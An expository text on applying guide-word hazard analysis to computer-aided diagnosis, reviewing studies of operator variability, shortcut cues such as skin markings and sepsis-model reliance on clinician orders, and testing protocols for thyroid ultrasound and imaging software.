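The method comes from the chemical industry, where engineers have used Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP) for about 50 years. A team of specialists divides a plant into parts and, for each part, combines a guide word, such as "no", with something that should happen there, such as "flow". The team then asks what happens if nothing comes through the pipe. When a deviation could cause harm, the team records its possible causes and ways to prevent it.

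Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) adapts HAZOP to computer systems by following the flow of information. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies SHARD to MammoBot, a two-armed research robot that supports people with reduced upper-body strength during a mammogram. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation. MammoBot does not diagnose, but the patient's position affects the image, so the analysis is a useful model for the operator's part of CADx.

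The team first drew the workflow as a diagram, with help from radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people who have limited mobility. The diagram has eight main stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient, with decision points between them. The team then applied five guide words to its actions and decisions. The right-hand column below gives versions of them for data going into a CADx program.

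| Guide word | Meaning for the robot | Question for CADx input |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It does not act when it should | Is something the software needs missing? |
| Commission | It acts without a valid reason | Has the software received something it should not have? |
| Early | It acts too soon | Did someone send the data before they were ready? |
| Late | It acts too late | Did the data arrive after they could help? |
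| Value | It uses or delivers a wrong value | Is the content wrong? |

For each deviation, Stefanakos and colleagues recorded possible causes, effects, means of detection and protection, a design recommendation and a hazard level. A "high" hazard has a direct or credible path to patient harm, and a "medium" one could become unsafe if nobody deals with it. "Low" covers contained problems, and "annoyance" covers delays, frustration and mild anxiety.

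At the X-ray stage, for example, "early" means that the exposure happens before the patient and the robot's arms are still. A failed interlock could cause this. The image would be poor and the patient would need a second dose of radiation, so the team rated the hazard high. The team recommended that the system block the exposure until it confirms that the patient is ready and stable and the radiographer has approved.

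Some guide words do not suit some steps. For a yes-or-no decision, "early" and "late" usually amount to a wrong or missing decision, and the team recorded them that way. The team also noted where a guide word did not apply, so that later readers could tell whether it had considered the question or forgotten it.

Timing problems were common wherever the radiographer, patient and robot had to coordinate. To examine human error more closely, the team added a second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines actions that someone omits, performs at the wrong time or performs when doing so is unsafe. The team listed the radiographer's errors separately from the patient's because they need different remedies, as do the errors of operators and readers.

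The hazard levels need adjusting for diagnosis. The MammoBot analysis rates deciding on a repeat image only after the patient has left as an annoyance, because it leads to a recall. But a patient with cancer may be harmed by the delay or may never come back. A CADx team should therefore rate each deviation by its effect on diagnosis and treatment as well as on the visit. The MammoBot team also worked from a workflow model and expert opinion, without observing the robot in a clinic, so its analysis can suggest what might go wrong but not how often.

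### Freezing the frame and marking the nodule

For the thyroid examination, a team would begin by listing the flows of data. There are at least six:

- the history, from patient to operator
- the live image, from probe to operator
- the frozen frame, from operator to software
- the box and outline around the nodule
- the result, from software to reader
- the reader's decision, from reader to patient record

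Applying five guide words to each flow gives 30 questions. The table covers the frozen frame and the outline. Its entries are examples for a clinic where the reader sees only stored frames, and its levels reflect the judgment that a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Operator freezes only one plane | Software accepts a single frame | Ragged edge in the other plane goes unseen; possible missed cancer | Require both planes before giving a result | High |
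| Commission | Operator marks inflamed tissue that is not a nodule | Thyroiditis resembles a nodule; software has no "no nodule" option | Needless biopsy | Experienced operator confirms the nodule first | Medium |
| Commission | Operator leaves measuring marks on the frame | Written report needs the nodule's size | Marks may alter the result | Send the software a clean copy | Medium |
| Early | Operator freezes while the image is moving | Patient swallows; clinic is busy | Blurred edge; error in either direction | Let the operator step back through the last few seconds | High |
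| Late | Operator marks the nodule after the patient has left | Clinic leaves analysis to the end of the session | Nobody can rescan a doubtful nodule | Run the analysis before the patient leaves | Medium |
| Value | Outline includes neighbouring tissue | Operator accepts the default outline | Software describes the wrong region; error in either direction | Enlarge the outline and ask the operator to accept or redraw it | High |
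| Value | Frame shows a different nodule from the one named in the report | Patient has several similar nodules | Benign result attached to a malignant nodule | Show the nodule's number and position beside the result | High |

The column of causes is the hardest to fill in well. If the team asks why a competent operator would accept a bad outline, it may find that the software presents the outline as finished and that correcting it takes several extra steps, both of which the manufacturer can change. Entering "operator error" as the cause leads only to the advice that operators should take more care.

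The team should then look for causes that appear in several rows. A busy clinic makes it more likely that an operator will freeze a moving image, skip the second plane and accept the default outline, all for the same patient. The team therefore can't simply multiply the probabilities of the three actions.

Each control also needs its own analysis. If the software requires two planes before giving a result, an operator in a hurry might send the same plane twice, which meets the rule without providing the missing view. The control also has to check that the second frame shows a different section of the same nodule.

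### Hazards that begin in training

Analysts can apply the same prompts to work done years before the examination. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, divide the analysis into three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the machine-learning component, and the inside of the model. In their method, HILLS, a danger at the whole-system level is a hazard. A problem at either of the lower levels is a latent hazard, because it can cause an accident only through its effects on the rest of the system.

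In thyroid ultrasound, a false "possibly benign" result shown to a reader would be a system hazard. If specialists had mistakenly labelled some cancers in the training images as benign, those labels would be a latent hazard. They harm nobody while they are only in a training file, but software trained on them may later repeat the mistake. At the lowest level, a layer that simplifies the image might discard fine detail at a nodule's edge.

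Qi and colleagues gave some guide words new meanings. "Less", which a chemical engineer might use for too little water, means too little data. They also added "wrong", "invalid" and "incomplete", along with "perturbed" for data an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data nobody can label properly. "Incapable" is a useful prompt in medicine because the team may not know the correct label for, say, a benign-looking nodule that was never biopsied.

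Separating the levels helps a team put a control in the right place. When a program repeatedly misreads blurred frames, the hospital can ask operators to rescan, but only the manufacturer can check whether the training set contained any. The hospital's record of the hazard should therefore name the possible latent cause and the person at the manufacturer who will investigate it.

It is harder to show that a particular latent hazard causes a particular system hazard. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guide word at different levels, but they acknowledge that experts often choose different words for the same problem. They also sketch a probability network linking causes, threats and remedies, but the probabilities are invented, and they describe its practical use as an open challenge. Their worked example is an underwater vehicle searching for its dock. The division into levels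 applies well enough to medicine, but a medical team will have to work out the causal links for itself.

### What went wrong in 266 reported incidents

Analysts can use guide words to identify possible hazards and incident reports for some evidence of what actually goes wrong. Researchers examined 266 reports that the FDA received between January 2015 and October 2021 about medical devices with machine learning. They began with a list of 508 products and kept only reports about devices they could confirm used machine learning, which left 25 devices.

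Two researchers read each report independently and classified its consequences and its main cause. They distinguished problems with the device from problems with its use, then recorded where each problem arose. A third researcher helped settle disagreements. Because each report received a single main cause, the researchers had to classify a user's slip that resulted from a confusing screen as either a device problem or a use problem.

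Data input was the main cause in 218 reports, or 82%. This category covered the device's own failure to acquire data. The researchers counted human input separately, and it was the main cause in only 11 reports, or 4%. In 203 of the 218 data input reports, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical faults and other breakdowns, such as scanner arms moving without a command, parts coming loose or scans stopping halfway. In the other 15, the device captured faulty data, such as an image with artefacts or a missing edge.

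One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. The researchers associate its reports mainly with failure to capture data. If all 184 were failures of this kind, data input caused 34 of the other 82 reports, or about 41%. That share is still large, but the 82% figure reflects the faults of one product more than those of medical software in general.

Use problems caused 18 reports, or 7%. These were the 11 cases of human input and seven in which someone used a device for something it was not meant to do. Ten of the 18 (56%) involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), a relative risk of about 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). In a rough recount without the mammography machine's reports, harm was still four to five times as common among use problems.

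The rules for reporting probably explain part of the difference. Manufacturers and hospitals must report a malfunction that could cause harm, even if it hasn't. If a nurse enters a wrong setting and notices in time, nothing has malfunctioned and often nobody files a report. The figures therefore don't establish that a typical human slip is four times as dangerous as a typical device fault, but they are reason enough for a team not to dismiss use problems just because there are few of them.

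One of the two deaths in the reports involved a cardiac ultrasound machine that a user had set up with their own imaging settings instead of the manufacturer's. The scan did not show signs of a badly leaking mitral valve, treatment came late, and the patient died, although the report could not establish how much the delay contributed. In guide-word terms, this was a wrong value in the settings, and the image gave no sign that anything was missing.

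In another case, a clinician planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop moved the target with an accidental click. The person who later approved the plan did not notice. Review by a second person is often listed as a control, and this case is a reason to test it before relying on it.

Only one of the 266 reports concerned a computer-aided detection product. This is weak evidence that such products are safe, because a poor frame can produce a normal-looking result, and months later nobody may connect the missed cancer with the software. Incident reports reveal loose parts better than they reveal misleading images, so a CADx team also needs the guide words.

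### Ink marks beside moles

HAZOP, a guide-word analysis, is based on the assumption that problems arise only when something departs from the intended design. It can therefore miss hazards that arise when clinicians mislead the software while doing exactly what they should.

Before removing a suspicious mole, surgeons often mark the skin beside it with ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how such marks affect a deep-learning program already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin), each containing 130 moles and melanomas. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the marks raised the program's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity,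 meaning that it labelled more benign moles as melanoma.

A likely explanation is that clinicians mark the moles that worry them. If marked moles are more often cancerous in the training images, a program can use the ink as a sign of cancer. Its apparent ability to recognise melanoma then depends partly on a doctor's opinion. The program can do well in a test with the same pattern and fail in a clinic that marks moles for other reasons, such as to keep track of them.

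The effect of surgical marks depends on what the program has to distinguish. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a study that kept images with these marks. Its researchers thought the marks were less of a problem because all the lesions were melanomas and needed removal. They accepted that, in theory, clinicians might have outlined the thicker, more suspicious ones more often. If so, a program could use the ink to help separate invasive melanomas from early ones without learning what either looks like.

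A team can catch this kind of hazard with guide-word analysis by stating the design intent more fully. Ink is not a deviation if the intent is only "the operator photographs the mole", but it is a commission if the intent is "the software receives an image of the mole and no sign of what anyone thinks of it". The measuring marks in the thyroid table could also reveal the operator's opinion, because an operator may measure a worrying nodule more carefully than a harmless one. A manufacturer can check whether the marks affect the software by running the same frames with and without them and counting how many results change.

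### Test orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion

Patient records contain many clues to what doctors were thinking. A test order, for example, shows that the doctor suspected something, even before the result arrives. A program trained on these records can learn to predict what the doctor already thinks.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well deep-learning models perform when trained only on administrative data that result from clinicians' actions. The data covered 42.9 million hospital admissions. One dataset contained demographic details, a second added information available at admission, and a third added charges from the first day in hospital. The researchers concluded, in a passage quoted by Salud Digital, that such models can perform nearly as well as models trained on fuller medical records.

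Despite that result, a hospital can reasonably use doctors' decisions as evidence to predict how many beds it will need. A diagnostic aid has a different purpose, because a doctor gains little from a prediction that depends on the doctor's own suspicion. Both kinds of program could be equally accurate on old records.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, provides a more direct test because treatment needs to start early. To warn of it, many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that calculates a score from the patient's record every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the model's scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

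An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test can be a sign that a clinician already suspects sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases studied, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. A program can therefore warn of sepsis before the patient meets the criteria but after the clinician has begun to suspect it.

Kamran and colleagues then calculated the model's performance three times, each with an earlier cut-off. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

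| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At the earliest cut-off, the model flagged about 750 of the 3,766 patients with sepsis, and 5% of its alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of all hospital stays involved sepsis, an alert gave the doctor almost no new information.

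Blood-culture orders seem to have been especially revealing. When the researchers excluded only predictions made after a blood-culture order, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they excluded only those made after an order for fluids. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports the 0.53 as 53% accuracy, but AUROC does not measure the share of patients a model classifies correctly.

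The fall in performance does not prove that the model depended on clinicians' suspicion, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less data in the record, which might make any model do worse. Orders are also an imperfect sign of suspicion, since doctors give antibiotics for many reasons. Kamran and colleagues built a simpler comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without current orders. A hospital could ask a manufacturer for the same comparison. If the full product beats the simple model only after doctors have begun ordering tests, the extra accuracy probably comes too late to help.

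Epic objected that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows, and a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that they had published evidence that it benefited patients. Both findings could be correct, because an alert that arrives after one doctor suspects sepsis may still prompt a nurse or speed up the antibiotics. In that case, the hospital should test the software as a reminder and not count on it to find patients everyone has overlooked.

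Part of the problem is how developers define the start of the disease. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. They suggested starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that developers often use to label training data. In the Michigan study, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met that study's criteria. The definitions differ, and recommending early treatment is easier for a written case than on a busy ward. Still, both results suggest that a model trained to predict sepsis before the patient meets the formal definition may have the wrong target.

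"Late" is the guide word for this hazard. The team should apply it to each piece of data by comparing when the software receives it with when the clinician has to decide. As the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) explains, data can make a model very accurate and still enter the record too late for the clinician to get ahead on treatment. A test on old records has to reproduce that timing so that the software doesn't use information from decisions that no one had yet made.

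### Typed histories and premature diagnoses

A clinician's input to a language model can state in plain words what the clinician suspects. The hazard table in ISO/TS 24971-2 does not cover such software, but the five guide words still work.

Suppose an 83-year-old woman has chest pain and shortness of breath a few days after a long flight. A blood clot in the lungs is one possibility. The doctor types a summary and asks a language model for possible diagnoses.

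- **Omission:** the doctor leaves out the flight.
- **Commission:** the doctor pastes in an old note that lists a drug she no longer takes.
- **Early:** the doctor writes "probably acid reflux" before examining her.
- **Late:** the doctor notices a swollen calf after reading the model's answer and does not add it.
- **Value:** the doctor types her age as 38.

A conventional form can reject an age of 830, but neither a form nor a language model can detect from the number alone that 38 should be 83. Negative findings are even harder to check, because "no leg swelling" may mean that the doctor looked and found none or didn't look. The model receives the same words in both cases and may rule out a clot based on an examination that never took place. An interface can reduce this risk by making "not examined" a separate answer.

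A premature diagnosis needs different treatment because it may be correct. Even when it is, it can make the model's answer less useful as a second opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two diagnoses are possible and that the doctor and the model each choose correctly 80% of the time. If they work independently and agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8 × 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

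If the model always repeats the doctor's suggestion, the two always agree, but the chance that they are right stays at 80%. If it repeats the suggestion in half of cases and judges independently in the rest, agreement raises the chance only to 86%. The doctor can't tell from the answer alone which situation applies, and may feel 94% sure in all of them.

A manufacturer can measure this by giving the model several versions of the same history. One version is accurate, another contains a wrong detail, and others add a correct or an incorrect suspected diagnosis. If the model answers 170 of 200 accurate histories correctly, but only 136 of those 170 after the tester adds an incorrect diagnosis, a fifth of the correct answers have become wrong. Because a language model may answer the same text differently each time, the tester should also run the accurate version twice and count how many answers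 change.

The tester should mix obvious mistakes with plausible ones. A model that flags a pregnancy in an 83-year-old may still miss a wrong drug dose or a diagnosis that no longer applies. It is also useful to record whether the model prompts the doctor to clarify conflicting details, since the doctor can then correct the input before there is an answer to follow.

A doctor can enter the findings first, save the model's answer, then add the suspected diagnosis and run the model again. If the answer changes, the doctor can see how much of the model's agreement came from the suggestion. This is better than leaving the doctor's opinion out altogether, because an experienced doctor may have noticed something that is hard to put into words, and the suspected diagnosis may be the only trace of it in the text.

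## Measuring how much the operator changes the result

A hazard table lists what an operator might do wrong, but not how often those mistakes would change the diagnosis. To find that out, researchers can ask several operators to scan the same patients and then run the software on every scan. If the software classifies a nodule as benign on one operator's frame and malignant on another's, the difference must come from the scan or from how the operator set up the analysis, because the nodule is the same.

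The results of this repeated-operator design fit into a grid with a row for each operator and a column for each patient. If a column contains only wrong answers, the software probably can't classify that nodule, whoever scans it. If a row contains unusually many wrong answers, that operator may be scanning in a way that doesn't suit the software. Wrong answers scattered across the grid suggest that results vary from one scan to the next, even with the same operator. To separate this scatter from lasting differences between operators, some operators need to scan the same patient more than once.

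Stored images can't be used to measure how much the operator changes the result if one expert acquired them all. In *Ultrasonography-based radiomics and computer-aided diagnosis in thyroid nodule management*, for example, a radiologist with 25 years of experience performed every scan. Adding readers or patients doesn't help, because each patient still has only one operator.

### The Copenhagen trial

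Edström and colleagues used the repeated-operator design at Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, with 20 operators and five patients. The operators were eight final-year medical students, three first-year registrars (doctors training as ear, nose and throat specialists) and nine senior registrars who used ultrasound every week. The students had two hours of training in thyroid ultrasound, and everyone had 30 minutes of training in S-Detect.

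Each patient stayed at one station with one ultrasound machine, and the operators moved between stations every ten minutes. At each station, the operator scanned the thyroid, measured the nodule and scored it on the European scale, then froze the best crosswise frame, ran S-Detect on it and scored the nodule again. A short description guided operators to the right nodule, which they would usually have to find themselves, so the trial may understate how much operators differ.

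The software's mean accuracy was 71.3%, ranging from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. It averaged 74.4% for the students, 60% for the first-year registrars and 72.2% for the senior registrars. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Two experts rated scanning skill from 1 to 5, giving the senior registrars an average of 4.3 and the students 2.6. Better scanning did not visibly improve the software's results, but with five patients only a very large benefit would have been clear.

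The results for each patient are more informative than the average.

| Patient | Appearance of the nodule | Diagnosis | Software correct |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | Solid, markedly dark, smooth edge | Papillary thyroid cancer | 15% |
| B | Partly solid, partly fluid | Benign goitre nodule | 90% |
| C | Fluid-filled | Benign cyst | 100% |
| D | Solid, irregular edge | Benign follicular adenoma | 100% |
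| E | Solid, irregular edge | Benign goitre nodule | 55% |

The software recognised the only cancer in scans taken by just three of the 20 operators. This failure is not apparent from the average score, because a program that called every nodule benign would have scored 80%.

Poor scanning probably doesn't fully explain the error for patient A, since the software gave the wrong answer for 17 operators with very different levels of skill. The cancer had a smooth edge, a rounded shape and no calcium deposits. Its main suspicious feature was its markedly dark appearance, a category S-Detect lacks. That may be why the software missed it, although one nodule isn't enough to confirm this. For patient E, the software's answers were close to chance, so the operator's choice of frame or outline probably made more difference.

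The software did not improve the operators' advice about biopsies either. Edström and colleagues used each operator's score and measurements to work out whether the patient should have a biopsy, then compared the result with the consensus of three experts. The advice was correct in 69.8% of cases before the operators saw the software's result and 69.3% afterwards. The students' accuracy fell from 74.4% to 67.1%, while that of the first-year registrars rose from 60% to 71.7%, but neither change was significant.

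Only 11 of the 90 recommendations that the researchers could analyse changed, four for the better and seven for the worse. Students made seven of the 11 changes. If good and bad changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 55% of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the software helped, but it does not establish that the software did harm.

*The human variable* (Athreya, Radhachandran and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the trial, breaks the changes down further. The operator added a biopsy that the experts recommended in four cases, dropped a recommended one in four, and added one that the experts advised against in three. The cyst was the only nodule the experts would not have biopsied, so all three needless biopsies must have been for patient C. But the software had labelled the cyst "possibly benign" in every recorded analysis. Its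 description of the nodule's features, which appears on the same screen as the verdict, may have influenced the operators. A study that records only whether readers follow the verdict would miss such an effect.

### Could chance explain the range from 40% to 100%?

Edström and colleagues cite the range as evidence that the operator substantially affected the software's diagnosis. A wide range can appear even when all operators are equally good, so the range alone does not show that some are reliably better than others. The calculation below, which is not part of the published trial, uses only the trial's accuracy figures for the five patients.

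Suppose every operator has the same chance of obtaining a correct software result for a given patient: 15% for A, 90% for B, 55% for E, and 100% for C and D. Suppose also that each operator's results for different patients are independent. Every operator obtains the correct result for C and D, two of the five patients, so nobody can score below 40%.

| Operator's score | Correct results among A, B and E | Chance for one operator | Expected number among 20 |
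|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 0 | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1 | 39.8% | 8.0 |
| 80% | 2 | 49.0% | 9.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 7.4% | 1.5 |

The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average, is

√(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 5 = 0.136, or 13.6 percentage points

The chance that at least one of the 20 operators scores 40% is

1 − (1 − 0.0383)²⁰ = 54%

and the chance that at least one scores 100% is

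1 − (1 − 0.0743)²⁰ = 79%

Each extreme is therefore more likely than not to appear among 20 equally good operators, and both would appear in 42% of such trials. In Copenhagen, a senior registrar also had the lowest score and at least one student scored 100%, which would be unexpected if experience were the main cause of the differences.

This doesn't prove that the operators were equally good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of them had a true accuracy of 80% and the other half 64%. The stronger group's chances of being right might be 25%, 100% and 75% for patients A, B and E, and the weaker group's 5%, 80% and 35%. A weaker operator would still score at least as well as a stronger one in about 36% of comparisons. With only five patients, the trial could easily miss a difference that matters to a hospital.

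The range shows that something about the scans or the analysis varied. But each operator scanned each patient only once, so nobody knows whether the senior registrar who scored 40% would have scored 80% the next day. The range therefore does not establish Athreya and colleagues' claim that, because the patients and software stayed the same, it "clearly isolates the operator as the primary source of variation". The commentary also suggests that novices reduced the software's accuracy by giving it poorer images. That fits the three first-year registrars but not the eight students, whose software results were slightly more accurate than those of the senior registrars. Athreya and colleagues are more convincing when they name the small number of patients as the main reason for caution.

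If a few operators consistently obtain poor results, a hospital can train them or have someone else scan. If everyone's results vary from scan to scan, training the lowest scorers will achieve little, and the hospital needs a check on every scan, such as analysing a second frame.

The trial provides good evidence that the software's answer can change between scans of the same nodule. Twenty operators make 190 possible pairs. The two operators in a pair received different answers in 51 pairs for patient A, 36 for B and 99 for E. Averaged over all five patients, two operators received different answers about 20% of the time.

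### Repeating the analysis on one stored image

The operators in Copenhagen each chose a frame, marked the nodule and accepted or corrected the outline, so their results can't show which step caused the disagreements. Studies that repeat only one step give some idea of how much that step contributes.

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images*, had S-Detect analyse the same image of each nodule twice. One sonographer had scanned 398 breast nodules in 261 women. An operator placed the cursor near the centre of each nodule, and S-Detect outlined and classified the nodule. At least four weeks later, an operator who did not know the first result repeated the analysis. The two results agreed for 391 nodules (98.2%).

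All seven changes were from "possibly benign" to "possibly malignant". The pathology results imply that two of these nodules were cancers and five were benign, so the second analysis found two more cancers but also raised five more false alarms. Liang and colleagues suggest that the software is biased towards malignant results to avoid missing cancers. This could explain a high number of malignant results in both analyses, but not why the second had more. If nothing had changed between the two analyses, all seven changes would be in the same direction only about 1.6% of the time. The operator placed the cursor by hand both times, so a small difference in its position is one possible cause.

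Results can vary more when the operator draws the outline by hand. In *Computer‐Aided Diagnosis in the Evaluation of Thyroid Nodules* (Piber, Nakano and colleagues, 2026), two physicians, each with over ten years of experience, outlined the same stored images of 150 nodules. The program AmCAD-UT then measured the nodules' features and recommended a biopsy, follow-up or no action. The two physicians' outlines led to the same recommendation in 84.7% of cases. When the physicians repeated the work 90 days later, each got the same recommendation as before in 90.7% of cases.

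Agreement also depended on the feature. It was 99.3% for whether a nodule was taller than wide, but 82.0% for whether its shape was oval, round or irregular. The 82.0% overstates the agreement on shape, because two people who mostly choose the most common category will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.96 for taller-than-wide and 0.43 for shape.

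The operators were specialists who had the same training and used the same screens and images. A clinic should therefore not assume that the software will give consistent results just because its calculations are automatic. Disagreement is likely to be greater when novices also have to obtain the image.

### Taking a second photograph or scan

A new image of the same patient in the same setting can change the program's result. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, a 2021 study of skin-cancer programs, includes 79 lesions that clinicians had photographed more than once. For 24 of them (30%), the program's estimate of the chance of melanoma was above the decision threshold for one image and below it for another. Some of these images looked very much alike to the human eye.

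*Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* (2023) describes a similar test with photographs of the cervix. A program classified each of two photographs from the same visit as normal, indeterminate or precancer, and the two results matched in 79% of patients. Most of the other pairs differed by one category, and only 23 of 920 patients (2.5%) had one normal and one precancer result. A report should give these more serious disagreements separately, because they count the same as a change from normal to indeterminate in the overall percentage.

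Operators can differ much less when the software measures a quantity. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted evaluation of cardiac function by oncology staff in chemotherapy patients* (2024), a cardiologist, two oncologists and a nurse used a handheld device to measure ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Their median results were all between 55% and 58%. The intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of variation in results that comes from real differences between patients, was 0.96.

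But even when the coefficient is high, measurements can have sizeable errors if the patients differ widely. In the same study, a repeat test of 21 patients gave a coefficient of 0.89. The average difference between the two measurements was 1.2 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the differences was 5.6, so roughly one difference in 20 would be more than 11 points from the average. One further patient had no usable result because the non-expert operator could not obtain a suitable scan. Studies that leave out such failures make the software look easier to use than it is.

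The choice of frame alone can make measurements vary widely. Ohashi, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Operator Variability and Validation of an AI-Assisted α-Angle Measurement System*, used a model of an infant's hip with a known angle of 70°. When software measured the angle on single frames chosen by orthopaedic residents, the average was 69.3° and the standard deviation 10.4°. When software also chose the frames, from video, the average was 69.2° but the standard deviation fell to 2.4°. For heart ultrasound, *Real-time deep learning-based image guiding and automated left ventricular measurements* reports that guidance combined with automated measurement reduced variability even among highly experienced operators.

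### CT dose and image reconstruction

CT operators usually follow a protocol chosen by their department, so one change to it can affect every patient. The protocol includes the radiation dose and the reconstruction method, which a computer uses to turn X-ray measurements into an image. Researchers can't ethically scan a patient many times to test these settings, but they can repeatedly scan a phantom, a physical model of the body.

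In *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose*, Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025) used a model head with three aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. They made three scans for each combination of 21 doses and two reconstruction methods, 126 in total. A commercial program from Aidoc analysed every scan. Five neuroradiologists viewed the same images and recorded whether they could see each aneurysm.

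| Aneurysm | Software marked it | Neuroradiologists could see it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Middle cerebral artery, 4 mm | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| Anterior communicating artery, 4 mm | 74.6% | 98.6% |
| Basilar artery, 2 mm | 2.4% | 95.4% |

The comparison favours the neuroradiologists because they already knew where the aneurysms were. The hospital also used the program outside its US clearance, which covers aneurysms larger than 5 mm, and applied no size limit under its European approval. The program's failure to mark the smallest aneurysm is therefore less surprising than its inconsistency on the others.

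With the department's usual reconstruction method, the software marked both 4 mm aneurysms on every scan at radiation doses of 8 mGy or more. With an older method, filtered back projection, it marked the anterior communicating aneurysm on 42 of 63 scans, down from 52 with the usual method. Some of these failures occurred at 15 and 19 mGy, although higher doses would normally be expected to produce better images. The neuroradiologists could see all three aneurysms at every dose above 2 mGy and rated the two methods about equally. A department that judged a new protocol only by how the images looked could therefore make the software less reliable without noticing.

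The software's results also varied between scans with the same settings. At 5 mGy with the usual method, it marked the smallest aneurysm on one of three scans. A single test scan after a protocol change would not reveal this inconsistency. Because the study covered one phantom, one scanner and one program, its dose limits should not be used as general safety limits.

### Mammography machines from different manufacturers

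Changing the machine can affect the result even more. In the VAIB study, Schurz, Solander and colleagues tested three commercial programs on Swedish screening mammograms (*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, 2025). Their main dataset included 6,028 people with breast cancer and 27,422 without it. Each program scores a mammogram for suspicion of cancer, and the user sets the cut-off above which the result counts as positive.

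The researchers set this cut-off so that the program would detect cancer at the same rate as two radiologists. They then applied one manufacturer's cut-off to the other's images. The table shows how the results differed from those with the correct cut-off, with ranges covering the three programs.

| Images used to set the cut-off | Images tested | Cancer detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
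| Philips | GE | 13.1% to 32.5% lower | 39.2% to 78.2% lower |
| GE | Philips | 10.6% to 33.4% higher | 62.9% to 442% higher |

A 442% increase means 5.4 times as many false positives, so a clinic that normally had 30 per 1,000 healthy people would have about 163. The opposite mistake might attract less attention, because staff would see fewer false positives while the program missed more cancers.

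Schurz and colleagues did not have the same people examined on both makes of machine. They found similar ages, breast densities and proportions of people with cancer across the sites, so these factors probably don't explain the difference between makes. But the programs also performed differently in two regions that both used GE machines, so the difference seems to depend on machine models, software versions and image processing as well as the manufacturer. If the experienced operators in a study use a new machine and the novices use an old one, the researchers can't tell whether skill or equipment caused any difference in their results.

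### A protocol for testing operators

A hospital or manufacturer should test the software with the people who will use it and on the patients it will serve. The operators should include the least experienced people who will be allowed to scan alone, and there should be enough of them that one unusual person does not determine the group's result. Three novices, as in Copenhagen, are too few. Operators should find the lesion themselves if they will have to do so in practice.

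The study should include easy, difficult and misleading cases. For thyroid software, these include cancers that look harmless, benign nodules that look suspicious, patients with several nodules, and patients with inflamed tissue but no nodule. Diagnoses should come from surgery, biopsy or adequate follow-up. The researchers must choose the cases without looking at the software's results, because selecting cases by how much the software's answers vary could make operators seem more or less important than they are.

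Five patients are too few for two reasons. The first is that chance has a large effect on each operator's score. With the same mix of difficulty as in Copenhagen, and with equally good operators, the spread would shrink as follows:

| Patients per operator | Standard deviation due to chance |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 13.6 points |
| 20 | 6.8 points |
| 40 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points |

The other reason is that five patients can't represent the variety of nodules in a clinic. All 20 of the trial's cancer scans were of the same cancer. The trial's 15% sensitivity could have been much higher or lower with a different cancer, and more operators would not have fixed this. Even with 30 cancers, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if results for the same cancer tended to agree closely.

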